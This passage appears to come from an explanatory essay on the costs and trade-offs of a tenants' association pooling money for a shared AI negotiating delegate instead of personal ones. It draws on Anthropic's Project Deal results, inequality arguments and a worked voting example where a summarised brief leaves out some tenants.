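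Separate agreements can also be costly for the landlord. *The Coasean Singularity?* predicts that cheap agents will lower the costs of communicating and making contracts, but may also cause congestion. If the landlord's staff spend ten minutes approving each deal, one joint agreement takes ten minutes and 100 separate agreements take almost 17 hours. The landlord might refuse to deal with tenants individually for that reason alone.

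### Pooling money for a stronger model

Sharing a delegate lets a group pay once for work that would otherwise be repeated. Suppose preparing for the talks means reading 5 million tokens of building reports, repair quotes and tribunal decisions. On Fable 5.2, that costs $40, or 40 cents per tenant. If 100 personal delegates each did the same research, it would cost $4,000. The tenants could avoid this by having one shared agent prepare a research file for all their personal delegates, which would still represent them separately.

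A group that pools its money can also afford a better model. Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much per token as Haiku 5.5 at its lower rate, for both input and output. If a hundred tenants can each afford a Haiku delegate for a negotiation, together they can pay for one Fable delegate for a negotiation of the same length and have a fifth of the money left over. They would still need to pay for combining their preferences. The sums are tiny for a short negotiation but matter if an agent works for days.

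The price of a strong model can also fall quickly. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the new version costs a fifth less than the previous one for both input and output. As strong models become cheaper, fewer people need to pool their money to afford one.

Project Deal, Anthropic's office marketplace, gives some idea of what a stronger model is worth. Claude Opus 4.5 got prices averaging just over $2.50 per item better than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did. In the real market, the average person sold about 2.7 items and bought about 2.7, so the better prices would be worth roughly $14 per person. Opus cost five times as much per token as Haiku, but an agent would have had to read about 3.5 million tokens before the extra input cost exceeded that gain.

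Anthropic also found that people with Opus completed about two more deals each. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The choice of model mattered more than instructions to bargain aggressively, which made no significant difference to prices once the researchers accounted for people's own asking prices.

Users barely noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. Members who each buy their own delegate may therefore not realise that a better one is worth paying for.

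A better price for the seller is a worse one for the buyer, so if the tenants all upgraded their models to bargain with one another, much of the advantage would cancel out. Pooling is more useful when they face an outsider, such as a landlord, who has a strong agent. Project Deal didn't test this, because nobody in it bargained on behalf of a group.

In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) argue that unequal access to agents could create new differences in power. They distinguish whether people have an agent, how good it is and how many they can run. Companies can reserve better planning, greater reliability and more tools for customers who pay for a premium service. People with fewer alternatives may also depend more on their agents, so a fault or an interruption would hurt them more.

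Sharp and colleagues discuss two public remedies. One is for a government to provide an agent itself or subsidise private ones. The other, called universal basic agency, is to guarantee everyone an agent of sufficient quality, even if some people have better ones. They also warn that a single public provider could weaken competition and lock people in to its service.

A shared delegate applies the same idea on a small scale. It gives every tenant access to the same model, including those who couldn't afford one or wouldn't know how to set one up. But a wealthy association can still outspend a poor one, and all the members depend on the same system. The argument by Sharp and colleagues is theoretical, and no one has yet measured whether pooled delegates reduce the inequality they describe.

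### Members' time

Human attention costs far more than most of the computation. Suppose an hour of a tenant's time is worth $20.

| Task | Minutes per tenant | Hours for 100 tenants | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving an interview | 10 | 16.7 | $333 |
| Checking a profile or brief | 5 | 8.3 | $167 |
| Answering one question during the talks | 2 | 3.3 | $67 |
| Attending a meeting instead of using a delegate | 120 | 200 | $4,000 |

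Interviewing and checking together take $500 worth of time, compared with $4,000 for a two-hour meeting. This is the main saving from using delegates, and it is the same for shared and personal ones. Even the uncached debate on the strongest models costs only $164 in input, which is less than it would cost to ask every tenant three questions during the negotiation.

Shorter interviews save time but can miss useful details. In Project Deal, interviews lasted less than ten minutes and didn't always produce much detail. One person's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic noted how closely the purchase matched his tastes, but asking what he had at home would have taken only seconds. Still, 46 percent of participants said they would pay for such a service.

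The time members save by not checking their delegates is a less certain gain, because mistakes that nobody looks for can make the deal worse. Few Habermolt users ever corrected their agents, so a group that plans on five minutes of checking per member may not get it.

### When a cheap delegate costs more

Suppose the association uses the Borda count, which picks D when every profile is included. To save tokens, its delegate works from a summary that leaves out the 15 lift tenants. D falls from 200 points to 170, while A keeps its 195 because the lift tenants ranked it last. The delegate therefore signs for A.

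When the building gets A instead of D, each lift tenant loses 5 points out of 10, a total of 75. The usual measure of welfare, the sum of everyone's scores, doesn't show this loss because it rises by 25. A group that wants to know how much misrepresentation harms people therefore has to count the misrepresented people's losses separately.

Personal delegates that read their own profiles and voted would have cost 40 cents more and included all 15 tenants. Saving the 40 cents isn't worthwhile if a point is worth even one cent to each lift tenant, because the 15 of them would lose 75 cents in total. A personal delegate would still vote wrongly if its tenant's interview never mentioned the lift.

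Members can catch both kinds of mistake by checking, but this costs more. If all 100 tenants spend five minutes on it, their time is worth $167. If a mistake would otherwise be certain, checking is worthwhile when each of the 15 would lose more than about $11. If the chance of a mistake is one in ten, each would have to lose more than $111, or about $9 a month over a year, which isn't much for a decision about rent or access to a building.

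The association could also ask 20 randomly chosen tenants to check whether the brief contains their main request. This would take about $33 worth of time, and the sample would have a 97 percent chance of including at least one of the 15 lift tenants. If that tenant noticed that the request was missing, the association could add it for all 15. This works much less well for a lone dissenter, who would have only a one-in-five chance of being asked.
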